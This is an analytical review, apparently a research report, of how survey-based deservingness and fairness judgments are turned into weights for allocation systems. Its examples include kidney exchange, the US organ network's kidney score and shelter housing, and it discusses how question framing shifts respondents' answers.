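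Gratitude had little effect on respondents' judgments. The effect was statistically insignificant in Germany and only just significant in the United States, and Knotz and colleagues dropped attitude from their list, which they renamed NICER (need, identity, control, effort, reciprocity). The data support their more careful statement that attitude has no consistent effect better than their claim that it does not matter, because including it slightly improved the model's fit in the American sample. The wording may also have weakened the effect, since the man who wasn't thankful thought he had earned his benefits by paying taxes, and many respondents may have found that reasonable.

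### People who allocate for a living

Teachers and caseworkers decide whom to help first as part of their jobs, so they might judge differently from the public. Jilke and Tummers, in *Which Clients are Deserving of Help*, ran a conjoint experiment with 349 American teachers. Each teacher saw three pairs of students who wanted help with a question, and chose which student in each pair to help as if there were time for only one.

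Being in the bottom 5 percent of the class rather than the top 5 percent raised a student's chance of getting help by 34 percentage points. Compared with being "somewhat lazy", being hard-working raised it by only six points, and being neither hard-working nor lazy raised it by nine. Teachers also favoured Black students over white students by 12 points and Hispanic students over white students by nine. The student's gender made no significant difference.

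Part of the gap between the 34-point and six-point effects comes from the choice of levels, since "somewhat lazy" is a mild criticism. Still, if the effects add up, a somewhat lazy student at the bottom of the class has a 28-point advantage over a hard worker at the top. An allocator that gave tutoring to the hardest workers would often choose students these teachers tended to pass over. But the teachers were a self-selected group. An email to 7,500 members of an educators' association brought only 114 replies, and a link in its newsletter brought most of the rest. They also said what they would do with imaginary students, and may act differently in class.

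Dietrich, Jankowski and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiation or Discrimination*, asked Germans to choose between two welfare recipients who each needed money to fix a broken refrigerator. Both were equally entitled to an advance payment, but the welfare office could pay only one immediately, and the other would wait four weeks. Household composition mattered most, with respondents favouring single parents with two children and couples with three over single adults and childless couples. They also favoured people who had lost their jobs through an accident or bankruptcy over those who had quit or been dismissed for wrongdoing, and were more likely to choose people who cooperated with the office.

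The 352 respondents who worked in the public sector gave much the same answers as the 1,336 in the private sector, although the researchers had expected public servants to discriminate less. Both groups slightly favoured Germans and disadvantaged Syrians. This is weak evidence about professional allocators, because the public-sector group included anyone who said they worked there, whether or not they had ever handled a welfare case. The student samples suggest that training or choice of career may matter. Future social workers favoured Syrians over Germans, and they were more forgiving than a general sample of students towards people who had caused their own unemployment.

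Knotz and colleagues and Dietrich and colleagues both surveyed Germans in 2019 and varied the number of dependants, but dependants mattered little in one survey and most in the other. This is probably partly because the surveys concerned different goods. When a benefit replaces a share of a man's salary, people tend to think about what he has paid in, while a refrigerator keeps food for everyone in the home. The format may also matter, since one survey used ratings and the other used forced choices.

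Respondents' judgments of need also depend on their beliefs about the economy. In *Welfare state deservingness in the era of mass higher education*, Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,916 Americans which of two recently unemployed workers should get greater income assistance from the government. All the workers had earned around the median salary. Among the roughly 2,000 respondents who received no extra information, a college degree lowered a worker's chance of being chosen by ten percentage points. Coming from an upper-class family rather than a lower-class one lowered it by about 40 points. Respondents also favoured women and older workers.

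Every worker had lost a job in the same way, so a simple division into lazy and unlucky doesn't predict these results. A degree might even have helped as a sign of effort. Diessner and colleagues attribute the penalty for graduates to need, because it was more than twice as large among people who strongly believed that graduates find new jobs more easily. When the researchers told the other half of the sample how computers and email had helped graduates and hurt other workers, the penalty grew by 2.6 points. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because respondents stated their beliefs after making their choices and may have adjusted the beliefs to fit, and because the information had no significant effect on how easily they thought graduates find jobs.

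### From unemployment to kidneys

Previous drinking is the trait in the kidney surveys that best fits the heuristic. A heavy drinker may seem responsible for being ill, and Knotz and colleagues cite transplant research in which people saw patients as less deserving if their lifestyle had contributed to their need for an organ. But people judge the sick somewhat differently from the unemployed. *The Role of the Deservingness Criteria* (Herke and Janky, 2021) cites work by Jensen and Petersen, who found that control matters less in health care because people usually think sickness strikes at random.

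Even the penalty for drinking has more than one possible explanation. Respondents may want to hold the patient responsible, or they may expect the new kidney to fail sooner. The control criterion applies only if drinking helped cause the illness, but the profiles in the survey by Freedman and colleagues gave the number of drinks and not the cause of the kidney failure. Respondents who would penalise drinking even if it had not harmed the kidneys are judging the patient's character.

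Dependent children are harder to classify as a reason for helping someone. In a Hungarian vignette survey, Herke and Janky found that need was the strongest predictor of which single mothers people thought deserved support, ahead of the effort and reciprocity that Petersen emphasises. Knotz and colleagues likewise count dependants as a sign of need, which makes sense when the help is an income that has to feed them. But a patient with three children doesn't need a kidney more than a patient with none. People who favour the parent are probably concerned about the children, who could lose a mother or father.

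Older people are favoured in some studies and younger people in others. Diessner and colleagues report that Europeans widely see the elderly as the most deserving of welfare, ahead of the sick, the unemployed and immigrants. Researchers often explain sympathy for older unemployed people by reciprocity, because these people have paid in for longer, or by control, because they struggle to find new work. Reciprocity would also favour a 70-year-old who needs a kidney, but Freedman and colleagues' participants tended to favour the 30-year-old, so they must have given more weight to something else. Answers about age and children may also depend on how the question is framed.

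Suppose a designer decides that the public cares about what people deserve, and so allocates every good using a single score based on effort, responsibility and past contributions. The score would rank a 55-year-old ahead of a 25-year-old for both unemployment benefits and kidneys. The public tends to favor that order for unemployment benefits but would mostly disagree with it for kidneys.

A mistaken theory can also fit the survey responses perfectly and fail on later cases. Suppose respondents favour patients with children, and the designers record this as a weight on need. The allocator then has to rank a patient who looks after a disabled brother and a rich patient with three children. If the public cares about whoever relies on the patient, both should get extra priority, regardless of wealth. If it cares about the family's finances, the rich patient should get none. The designers can't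 distinguish these theories with a survey that mentions only the number of children, so they would need new vignettes that vary caring duties and wealth separately.

A general score for deservingness would also reflect identity. Dietrich and colleagues argue that officials may legitimately respond to need and behaviour but not to nationality or ethnic background. Respondents don't separate these factors when they rate how deserving someone is. In Knotz and colleagues' survey, for example, they chose lower benefits for foreign-born men. Designers who want to use only some of these judgments have to estimate each one separately.

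### Is the heuristic automatic?

Researchers disagree about how the heuristic works. On one view, it helps poorly informed people reach opinions that fit their values, much as a voter who knows little about policy can rely on a candidate's party. Petersen and his co-authors argue instead that signs of effort or bad luck trigger a reaction that has little to do with the values or knowledge of the person judging.

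The largest test used the European Social Survey, which gave each of 44,387 people in 23 countries one of four descriptions of an unemployed person: someone aged 20 to 25, someone in their fifties, a single parent with a three-year-old, or someone of no stated age or family status. Respondents said how much of the benefit the person should lose for turning down a job with much lower pay, turning down a job that required much less education, or refusing unpaid work in the neighbourhood. Grand and Tiemann (2020), in *The Deserving and the Undeserving*, concluded that the effects of the descriptions depended on national context. But Grand, Fink and Tiemann (2023), in *Deservingness als Heuristik oder als Automatismus?*, later judged from the same experiment that deservingness works more like an automatic response that doesn't depend on context.

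They infer this because very different people in very different countries react alike, which they take to mean that values and culture can't have much influence. But people could also react alike because they have thought about it and agree, for example, that the parent of a small child can't afford to lose the money. To show that a reaction is automatic, researchers would need more direct evidence, perhaps from timing the answers or distracting respondents while they decide. The experiment also did not directly compare the lazy with the unlucky, because the descriptions varied only age and family status, and all four people described had lost a job and were looking for work.

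Other results suggest that people don't all judge deservingness by the same reflex. *Who Cares If They Need Help* reports that the influence of deservingness cues depends on humanitarianism, the belief that people should help others in need. In *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices, but weights on recipient effort vary*, participants could give money they had earned to recipients with different incomes and levels of effort. When the recipient's effort was clear, most participants responded to both need and effort, but they differed in how much weight they gave effort. People do seem to share a tendency to notice effort and luck, whether or not it is automatic. The differences in weight matter more to an allocator than this shared tendency, because most real choices involve a patient who ranks higher on one criterion and lower on another.

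### Error or moral principle?

Whether people judge automatically or slowly doesn't determine whether they are right. Petersen advises caution about these intuitions because the solutions they suggest probably worked for small groups of our ancestors but may not work for a modern welfare state. Foragers could see for themselves who was idle, but voters judging millions of strangers can't, and may fall back on stereotypes.

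*Need, Compassion, and Support for Social Welfare* reports four studies and finds that people feel compassion for those in absolute need and, independently, for those who have suffered a sudden misfortune. As a result, they see people whose circumstances have worsened sharply as more deserving, which the paper calls a potential inefficiency. Whether this is inefficient depends on the purpose of the benefit. Putting a manager who has just lost her job ahead of someone who has been poor for years is a mistake if the aim is to relieve poverty, but it may be right if the aim is to insure people against sudden losses.

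Some philosophers defend a principle close to the heuristic, luck egalitarianism, which holds that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. Someone can hold this principle after careful thought and still misapply it. Suppose a respondent ranks a heavy drinker last because she thinks drinking destroyed his kidneys. If it didn't, she has made a factual error and might change her answer on learning the truth. If she would still rank him last after learning the truth, her judgment is moral, and whether an allocator should follow it is a separate question.

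## How are the weights built into an allocation system?

The designers of an allocator must decide where in its calculations the weights go, and this can matter more than the weights themselves. Freedman and colleagues give the most complete example. They began by asking people which traits should count at all and ended with a matching algorithm that they ran through years of simulated kidney exchange. They call it a proof of concept and do not advocate using their weights for real patients.

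### From open answers to scores

In the opening survey, participants had to name four acceptable traits and four unacceptable ones in their own words. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and dropped anything the existing US algorithm already covered, such as medical compatibility. They kept only categories that participants named as acceptable more often than unacceptable. The published list has eight categories, from age at the top to the patient's attitude at the bottom, which participants named as acceptable six times and never as unacceptable.

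Only the three most-mentioned features went into the main survey: age, health problems that people can control, and other health problems. Freedman and colleagues set the cutoff where support dropped sharply, from 44 mentions for the last of these to 18 for having dependants. But answers to an open question depend on what comes to mind as well as what people approve of. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that many more people might have approved of using criminal records if asked directly. Because dependants fell below the cutoff, the allocator does not consider whether a patient has small children, although 18 answers favoured counting dependants and only five opposed it.

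The researchers pooled the 8,092 choices from the main survey and fitted two versions of a Bradley–Terry model. In both, a patient's chance of being chosen over another is that patient's score divided by the sum of the two patients' scores. The first version gives each of the eight patients a separate score. The second starts each score at 1 and multiplies it by a fixed factor for each unfavourable trait: 0.089 for being 70, 0.132 for heavy drinking and 0.291 for skin cancer in remission.

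| Patient | Separate score | Score from trait factors |
|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.012 |
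| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The published table seems to list the trait-factor scores beside the wrong patients. In the order shown here, the factors multiply correctly and the scores match participants' choices. Both methods then rank the eight patients in the same order.

The top patient's score is about four times the next patient's, so under the model the odds are about four to one that a participant would pick the top patient over the other. It does not mean that saving the top patient is four times as important, because nobody in the survey had to choose between saving one person and saving several.

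### Why use the scores only to break ties?

In a kidney exchange, the algorithm looks for cycles in which each donor gives a kidney to the next pair's patient and the last donor gives to the first patient. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. This keeps cycles short, usually two to four pairs.

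Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others but not both, so two patients will get kidneys and one will not. The standard algorithm may choose either swap, depending on details of the software.

Freedman and colleagues' algorithm solves the problem twice. It first ignores the scores and finds the largest number of patients it can match, Q. It then solves this problem:

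maximise the total score of the matched patients, subject to matching at least Q patients

In the example, the patient with the higher score gets the swap. If another set of cycles could match three patients, the algorithm would choose that set regardless of their scores.

A light-drinking 30-year-old without cancer has a score of 1, while 14 patients, two of each of the other seven kinds, have a combined score of about 0.97. Without the limit on numbers, an algorithm that maximised the total score would therefore save the one patient and leave the other 14 without kidneys. No participant endorsed anything like this. The scores summarise the survey reasonably well, but adding them up wrongly treats them as measures of how much good each transplant does.

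The researchers tested the tie-breaker in 20 five-year simulations, with daily matching and a 50 percent chance that each match would go ahead. The algorithm matched about 62 percent of the pairs that entered, with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, patients at the top of the table found a match nearly twice as often as those at the bottom.

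Almost all of the difference was among the pairs that are hardest to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms because they rarely competed for a match. So a tie-breaker that sounds minor can largely decide the outcome for a type-O patient. If the weight on drinking is wrong, heavy drinkers with type O will keep losing ties.

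The researchers also replaced the scores with numbers running from 1 down to 0.993 in equal steps. This hardly changed who got matched. Most ties probably come down to a choice between two patients, in which case only the order of their scores matters. This suggests that small errors in the weights matter little, but errors large enough to reverse the order of two patients could still change who gets matched.

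The guarantee about the number of transplants covers only a single day's matching. Today's matches affect who is available tomorrow, so a tie-breaker could in principle reduce transplants over several years, although it did not in these simulations. The guarantee also gives no protection when there is one kidney from a dead donor and a long list of patients. There will be one transplant whoever receives the kidney, so every patient is tied and the tie-breaker alone determines who gets it.

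### Using a range of preferences

A single score also hides disagreement. Most participants preferred the light-drinking 30-year-old without cancer to the heavy drinker of the same age, but some did not, and with a fixed score every such tie is decided against their preference. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) reanalysed the same answers with a model economists use to study how consumers' tastes differ. The model estimates the average weight on each trait and how much the weights vary from person to person.

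Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the revised algorithm draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor. The algorithm still matches as many patients as possible and uses the weights only to choose between solutions that match the same number of patients.

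Freedman judged the results by each recipient's rank, from 1 to 8, under the weights drawn for that donor. Over 50 simulated runs, the median average rank was 3.24 with the varying weights, 3.66 with the fixed score and 4.06 with no scores. All three algorithms matched about 62 percent of patients. The fixed-score algorithm matched the top kind of patient almost every time, while the varying-weights algorithm sometimes put other patients first.

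The better average rank is weak evidence for the new algorithm, because the test uses the same randomly drawn weights that the algorithm is designed to satisfy. A better argument for it is that patients whom the majority ranks low sometimes win. But the algorithm also adds a random error to each score, so some of those wins reflect noise rather than a minority view. Two patients with identical traits can also get different results because of the draw, as in a lottery.

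### Letting each answer choose the next question

Surveys with more attributes than the kidney survey have too many pairs for anyone to judge them all. Asking questions at random wastes time on comparisons whose answers are already easy to predict. In *active elicitation*, a computer uses each answer to select the next question.

Suppose a woman cares about two outcomes of a hospital policy, the life-years it saves and how equally it treats age groups. She gives weight w to life-years and 1 − w to equality. Policy A scores 0.9 on life-years and 0.3 on equality, while policy B scores 0.6 and 0.8. She should prefer A if

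0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w)

which means that w is above 0.625. If she picks A, the computer can discard all lower values of w and ask only questions that help it choose between the remaining ones.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested a method of this kind on policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. They randomly generated 25 policies that prioritized patients by age and days waited, then simulated each policy's results using British data from 2020. Participants compared these results rather than individual patients. The results included life-years saved and each age group's chances of getting a bed and of surviving. Simulating policies avoids a practical problem with mixing outcomes at random, which can produce attractive combinations that no policy could achieve.

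The 25 policies form 300 pairs, and the method asks about ten of them. For each question it could ask next, the computer assumes the least helpful answer, finds the policy it would then recommend, and calculates how good that policy would be under the least favourable weights still possible. It then asks the question that gives the best result in this worst case. The aim is to find a policy the person will like, which usually takes fewer questions than measuring all of their weights precisely.

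Each of the 193 participants answered ten adaptively chosen questions and ten random ones, then compared the policies the computer recommended from each set. Thirty-eight were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same. Of the other 155, 94 preferred the policy from the adaptive questions and 61, or about two in five, preferred the one from the random questions. The whole questionnaire took six and a half minutes on average, which is short enough to be useful with doctors or patients who won't sit through hundreds of comparisons.

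With this method, one mistaken answer can misdirect all the later questions. If the woman's weight on life-years is really 0.6, she should slightly prefer policy B, which she would score at 0.68 against 0.66 for A. If she picks A by mistake, the computer rules out her true weight and asks only about values above 0.625, so she may never see a question that would expose the error. Random questions are less efficient, but her answers to some of them would probably contradict the mistake.

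Johnston and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing for inconsistent answers. When a person picks A, the computer rules out only the weights that would make A worse than B by more than a certain margin. With a margin of 0.1, it would keep every value of w from 0.5 upwards, including the woman's true weight. Each answer then rules out fewer weights, so a cautious designer needs more questions.

The right margin depends on how often people change their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave participants the same kidney choices repeatedly over two weeks and found that they departed from their usual answers to controversial choices about 10 to 18 percent of the time. Answers were less stable when participants found a choice harder. This is a particular problem for active elicitation, which tends to select comparisons where the answer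 is uncertain. If each answer had an independent 15 percent chance of being unstable, only about one person in five would give ten stable answers to ten questions.

Unstable answers can also look like real disagreement. In Johnston and colleagues' experiment, 128 of the 193 participants gave a unique series of answers to the adaptive questions. The researchers take this as a sign of diverse preferences, and many people's preferences surely do differ, but a few careless clicks would also make someone's series unique. A margin for random mistakes would not help if the survey's wording pushed all of a person's answers in the same direction.

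### The US organ network's kidney score

OPTN has used paired comparisons in the design of a real policy, though it had not finished that policy at its last detailed update. Its existing kidney rules sort patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. Under the planned system, each patient would instead get a composite score:

score = sum of (weight × rating) over all attributes

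The rating shows how strongly an attribute applies to the patient, and the weight shows how much the attribute counts.

In the 2022 exercise, participants compared eight attributes on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance), and analysts combined the answers into a weight for each attribute. Larkin reports that medical urgency ranked first and living close to the donor's hospital ranked last. Participants were split over whether to prioritize children or people who had previously donated an organ.

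Larkin published one set of weights that pooled all participants, one that counted six groups equally, and one from the kidney committee. Pooling gave transplant hospital staff most of the influence. Counting groups equally gave the handful of people listed as general public or other as much influence as all the hospital staff together.

The written comments reveal more about what the weights leave out. Several participants wanted nearby patients to get priority for kidneys with a short expected life, which tolerate transport poorly, but not for better kidneys. A single weight on distance cannot represent this preference. One participant wanted to know whether a patient's own behaviour had contributed to the medical urgency, which is the control criterion from research on welfare. Others argued that past donors had earned their priority, or that prioritising them would encourage more people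 to donate. Both are reasons for the same weight, but only the second depends on whether donors respond to the incentive.

Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, reports that the committee used the answers to choose an initial set of weights, some of which varied with the quality of the donated kidney, and sent these for simulation in spring 2022. The committee then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to search for better weights. It specified the results it wanted, such as no loss of access for patients with blood types O and B, and the researchers looked for weights that would come close to producing them. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* presents results from 50,000 simulated policies and highlights four that balance the objectives differently.

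So the committee used the participants' answers as a starting point and later moved away from them. This was reasonable, because participants could say that children should have high priority but couldn't know what weight would give children the right share of kidneys once every other attribute was in the score. That weight depends on who is on the waiting list and which kidneys become available, so finding it requires a simulation.

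The weights also have little meaning without the rating scales, which the exercise did not cover. On the committee's scale for distance, a patient gets full points up to 50 nautical miles from the donor's hospital, 85 percent at 250 miles and 25 percent at 500. Someone who considered distance fairly unimportant might still object to the steep drop between 250 and 500 miles. The committee chose that drop, which affects the ranking as directly as the weight does.

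In September 2023, OPTN's board told the committee to pursue further goals, including reducing the number of donated kidneys that go unused. The committee then considered giving more points for proximity to the donor's hospital, the attribute participants had ranked last. Participants had been asked which patient should have priority, and living nearby doesn't give a patient a stronger moral claim. Distance matters for a different reason if sending a kidney to a distant patient makes it more likely to go unused. The committee also considered removing the priority of children and past donors for the kidneys with the shortest expected life, because those patients would be unlikely to accept them.

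In January 2025, the committee was still working on the weights and had not produced a final proposal. Its position in 2026 is less clear. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, says the United States has moved from fixed regions to sharing based on distance. This general description of organ sharing is consistent with the kidney score not yet being in force, but it is too general to confirm that.

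### Weighted sums and strict tiers

OPTN's plan would replace classes with a weighted sum, which can change who receives an organ even if the priorities stay the same. In a weighted sum, a patient can make up for a disadvantage on an important attribute with advantages on others. In strict tiers, the allocator compares patients on the most important attribute and looks at the next one only if they are tied.

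Freedman and colleagues' trait factors show the difference. Being 70 lowers a patient's score the most, followed by heavy drinking and then cancer. Suppose the only kidney could go to a 70-year-old light drinker without cancer or to a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer. Taking logarithms turns the factors into weights that can be added:

- 70-year-old: −2.42 for age
- 30-year-old: −2.03 for drinking and −1.23 for cancer, or −3.26 in total

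The weighted sum gives the kidney to the 70-year-old. Strict tiers with age at the top give it to the 30-year-old, no matter how many other problems that patient has. Participants' choices fit the sum better, since the model implies that about 70 percent of them would pick the 70-year-old. A designer who built tiers using only the order of importance from this survey would go against most participants.

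Tiers can still be right for some pairs of goals. The rule that more transplants always come first, with scores used only to break ties, is a strict tier. Freedman and colleagues adopted it because their survey contained no evidence about how to weigh the number of patients against their traits. A designer may also want to guarantee, for instance, that no amount of waiting time will put another patient ahead of one who will die without an immediate transplant.

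The effect of tiers also depends on how scarce the good is. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare tiers with a system that gives each category of people a fixed share of the supply. They call this weighted prioritisation, but the weights are those shares, not points in a person's score. Fixed shares give every category something, whereas tiers serve everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with a lottery deciding who gets the good in the category where the supply runs out.

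They applied both systems to October 2024 data on people in shelters in a large North American city, with enough permanent housing for 5 percent of them. When families came strictly first, single adults got nothing. Refugees were also 26 percent more likely than non-refugees to get housing because a larger share of them were in families, even though refugee status was not part of the rule. When 70 percent of the housing was reserved for families and 30 percent for single adults, the gap fell to 13 percent.

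The absolute gap under tiers looks small, at 5.5 percent of refugees against 4.4 percent of others. Moon and Guha argue that applicants may care more about the ratio, which can become extreme when housing is scarce. If 40 percent of one group and 1 percent of another receive housing, the first group's members are 40 times as likely to get it. If both shares rise by one percentage point, the absolute gap stays at 39 points but the ratio falls to about 20.

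Fixed shares can also mislead designers because a person's chance depends on the size of their category as well as its share. Suppose 800 families and 200 single adults apply for 100 homes, with 70 homes going to families and 30 to single adults. Each family then has about a 9 percent chance of getting a home, and each single adult has a 15 percent chance, even though the designers gave families more than twice the weight.

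## How much does the framing of the question change the answer?

Designers who build survey weights into an allocator assume that a differently worded survey would have produced roughly the same weights. Whether that is true depends on what changed between the two surveys. Researchers use "framing" for at least four kinds of change, and a shift in the answers means something different for each.

| What changes | Example from a kidney survey | What a shift in the answers suggests |
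|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | Who should get the one kidney, or which of the two patients should go without? | People are answering the same question inconsistently |
| A cue | Who should get it, or what would be most fair? | The cue reminded people of something, or changed what they took the question to be |
| The options | Patient A or B, or else A, B or a lottery | People may be choosing something they couldn't choose before |
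| The good or setting | A kidney, or tuition aid | People may have a different view about each good |

A *framing effect*, in the strict sense, is a change in answers caused by how a choice is presented rather than by what is at stake. A study can isolate one only by changing the wording while keeping all the facts and options the same.

### The same facts in different words

The best-known example is *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option.

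Another 155 students read the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second carried a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time only 22 percent chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explain it by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further life adds less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, or about 14.1, while the gamble is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option looks better. Counted as deaths, the certain option is worth −√400, or −20, and the gamble is worth two-thirds of −√600, or about −16.3. Now the gamble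 looks better, although the programmes haven't changed. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but this example doesn't need that.

"200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions are not quite equivalent. The students had instructions to treat the estimates as exact, but some may have overlooked the instructions.

An allocator rarely has to choose between a certainty and a gamble of this kind, so the disease problem shows what a framing effect is better than it shows how large one would be in a kidney survey. Gamliel and Peer (2010) studied a choice much closer to the allocator's in *Attribute framing affects the perceived fairness of health care allocation principles*. They told students that 50 patients would die without a heart transplant and that the hospital expected only 25 hearts. Some students rated the fairness of four rules for deciding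 which 25 patients would receive a heart. Others rated the same rules restated as ways to decide which 25 would not. Both versions of a rule divide the patients in the same way. For example, giving hearts to the 25 patients least responsible for their illness means refusing them to the 25 most responsible.

Other students answered the same questions about lungs or an AIDS vaccine. The table shows average fairness ratings out of 7, first for the "receive" wording and then for the "not receive" wording.

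| Rule | Hearts | Lungs | AIDS vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | 6.23, 5.50 | 5.86, 4.87 | 5.17, 4.37 |
| Longest wait | 5.03, 4.00 | 5.48, 4.33 | 3.50, 2.93 |
| Least responsible for illness | 3.63, 2.97 | 4.02, 2.74 | 4.30, 3.23 |
| Random draw | 4.03, 3.87 | 4.70, 4.48 | 4.43, 4.87 |

Students rated every rule that ranks patients as less fair when they read about the patients who would go without. Across the three goods, the rating of each of these rules dropped by a little over half a standard deviation, while the rating of the random draw did not change. For lungs, students rated waiting time as fairer than the draw under one wording and slightly less fair under the other. For the vaccine, need and the draw switched order in the same way. Each group had only 30 to 46 students, so these switches could be due to chance, but the ratings of the ranking rules fell in all nine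 comparisons.

In a second experiment, 230 students each judged only one rule, answering ten questions instead of one. For hearts, the drop was similar for waiting time and responsibility, but for the vaccine, the rating of the responsibility rule stayed exactly the same. Gamliel and Peer think the wording matters because "receive" has pleasant associations and "not receive" has unpleasant ones. A draw may be unaffected because it doesn't count against anyone in particular. Most surveys ask only who should get the organ, so they will tend to find more support for ranking patients than surveys that ask who should be refused.

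These were ratings of general rules, but wording can also change the weights that researchers estimate from people's choices. In *You've Been Framed*, an experiment on contraceptives, each percentage point of effectiveness counted 18 percent more under a negative description than under a positive one. *Framing the Default* compared people who had to choose one of two medications with people who had to reject one, which is the same decision when there are only two options. The first group chose the cheaper medication 74.9 percent of the time, while the second group kept it 58.4 percent of the time.

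### When the good itself changes

In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) varied the good being allocated, the wording of the question and a cue in one experiment. They recruited 747 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten pairs of invented people who differed at random in age, race, criminal history, health, occupation, children, upbringing and political party.

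The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 16 versions of the question. The good was housing for people with nowhere to live, tuition aid at a community college, a life-saving resource for COVID-19 patients, or a device that eases the mild discomfort some of those patients have. Participants either gave the good to one of two people or took it away from one of them. Half the versions asked which outcome would be "most fair", and the rest didn't mention fairness.

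Participants' preferences depended heavily on the good being allocated. Older people were more likely than average to get housing or pain relief, but less likely to get tuition aid or the life-saving resource. Seventy-year-olds won only about 40 percent of their tuition aid comparisons. Participants strongly favoured physically disabled people for housing. For the life-saving resource, they favoured diabetics and disfavoured people with mental health problems. Doctors and nurses had no advantage over other occupations in either COVID-19 setting, which is surprising given how much public praise they were getting.

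Hannan and colleagues say the reversal for age would have been hard to predict. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that pain relief and a home help someone immediately, whereas most of the benefit of a college course or a saved life comes in later years, and a 70-year-old has fewer years left. If this is right, participants consistently cared about benefit, and age mattered differently because the goods provide that benefit at different times. A system that allocated ventilators using the age weight from a housing survey would still weight age in the wrong direction.

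Some weights did carry over. For all four goods, participants favoured people with two children over people with none, and people with no record or a non-violent one over people with a history of violent crime. But a stable weight can still be a bad one to use. Participants mostly ignored race when the profile stated it, yet relied heavily on criminal history. Hannan and colleagues point out that a model using criminal history would reproduce the racial inequality of the American justice system. This problem remained when the good or the wording changed.

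The answers also depended on the respondent's party. Democrats gave almost 10 percent more to fellow Democrats, and Republicans gave about 5 percent more to fellow Republicans. Democrats favoured people who grew up poor over people who grew up upper class, while Republicans showed no significant preference.

After the ten choices, participants rated how important each attribute had been to them. Most participants' ratings matched their choices fairly well, except on health, which they thought they had relied on much more than their choices showed. The gap was largest for the life-saving resource. Participants may have misjudged what drove their choices, or they may have wanted to help whoever was sickest but found it hard to judge who that was from descriptions like "diabetic" or "physically disabled".

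### Did the wording matter?

For each good, Hannan and colleagues tested whether people who saw different wordings weighed the attributes differently, using the F-test that Leeper and his co-authors recommend. The table gives the p-values. Each is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect.

| Good | "Most fair" or no mention of fairness | Giving or taking away |
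|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Life-saving resource | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Tuition aid | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Pain relief | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Three of the eight tests had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, and all three were for the less serious goods. Hannan and colleagues leave open the possibility that people have firm views about life and death, and that wording only affects their views on smaller matters. Their caution seems about right, because the evidence for this is thin.

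The first problem is that the experiment was small, with only about 47 participants in each of its 16 versions. Pooling versions helps somewhat, since each test then compares about 93 people with 93 others. Even so, by a rough calculation, the margin of error on the effect of a wording is about five percentage points either way for a given age, and about ten for a given occupation. The experiment would probably not have detected a change of wording that moved 70-year-olds from 45 to 48 percent.

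If wording never mattered and the eight tests were independent, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one result below 0.05. The chance of three or more would be only about six in a thousand, so wording very likely had an effect in at least one test. A common and strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006. Only the difference between giving and taking away tuition aid remains significant at that level.

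A significant result for one good and a non-significant result for another also do not show that the two goods differ. The p-values for giving versus taking away were 0.03 for pain relief and 0.11 for the life-saving resource, which are not far apart. To show that wording matters less when lives are at stake, the researchers would have had to test the difference between the goods directly.

Another problem with the life-saving comparison is that it changed the resource along with the wording, as Hannan and colleagues mention in a footnote. Participants who gave the resource allocated a new treatment that improved the odds of survival by 50 percent, while those who took it away removed a ventilator. Hannan and colleagues used different resources because it made little sense to take back a treatment. The effects of the two changes might have cancelled out, or neither change might have mattered.

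Even for tuition aid, giving and taking away aren't strictly equivalent. One person ends up with the money either way, but someone who loses aid may already have enrolled and made plans. Participants who had to take the aid away were less hard on older people and people with mental health problems than those who had to give it. They may have thought it worse to withdraw help from someone vulnerable than never to offer it, a moral distinction many people would defend. Gamliel and Peer's experiment is smaller and its students are less varied, but it is a better test of framing in the strict sense because nobody in its scenario has the organ at the start.

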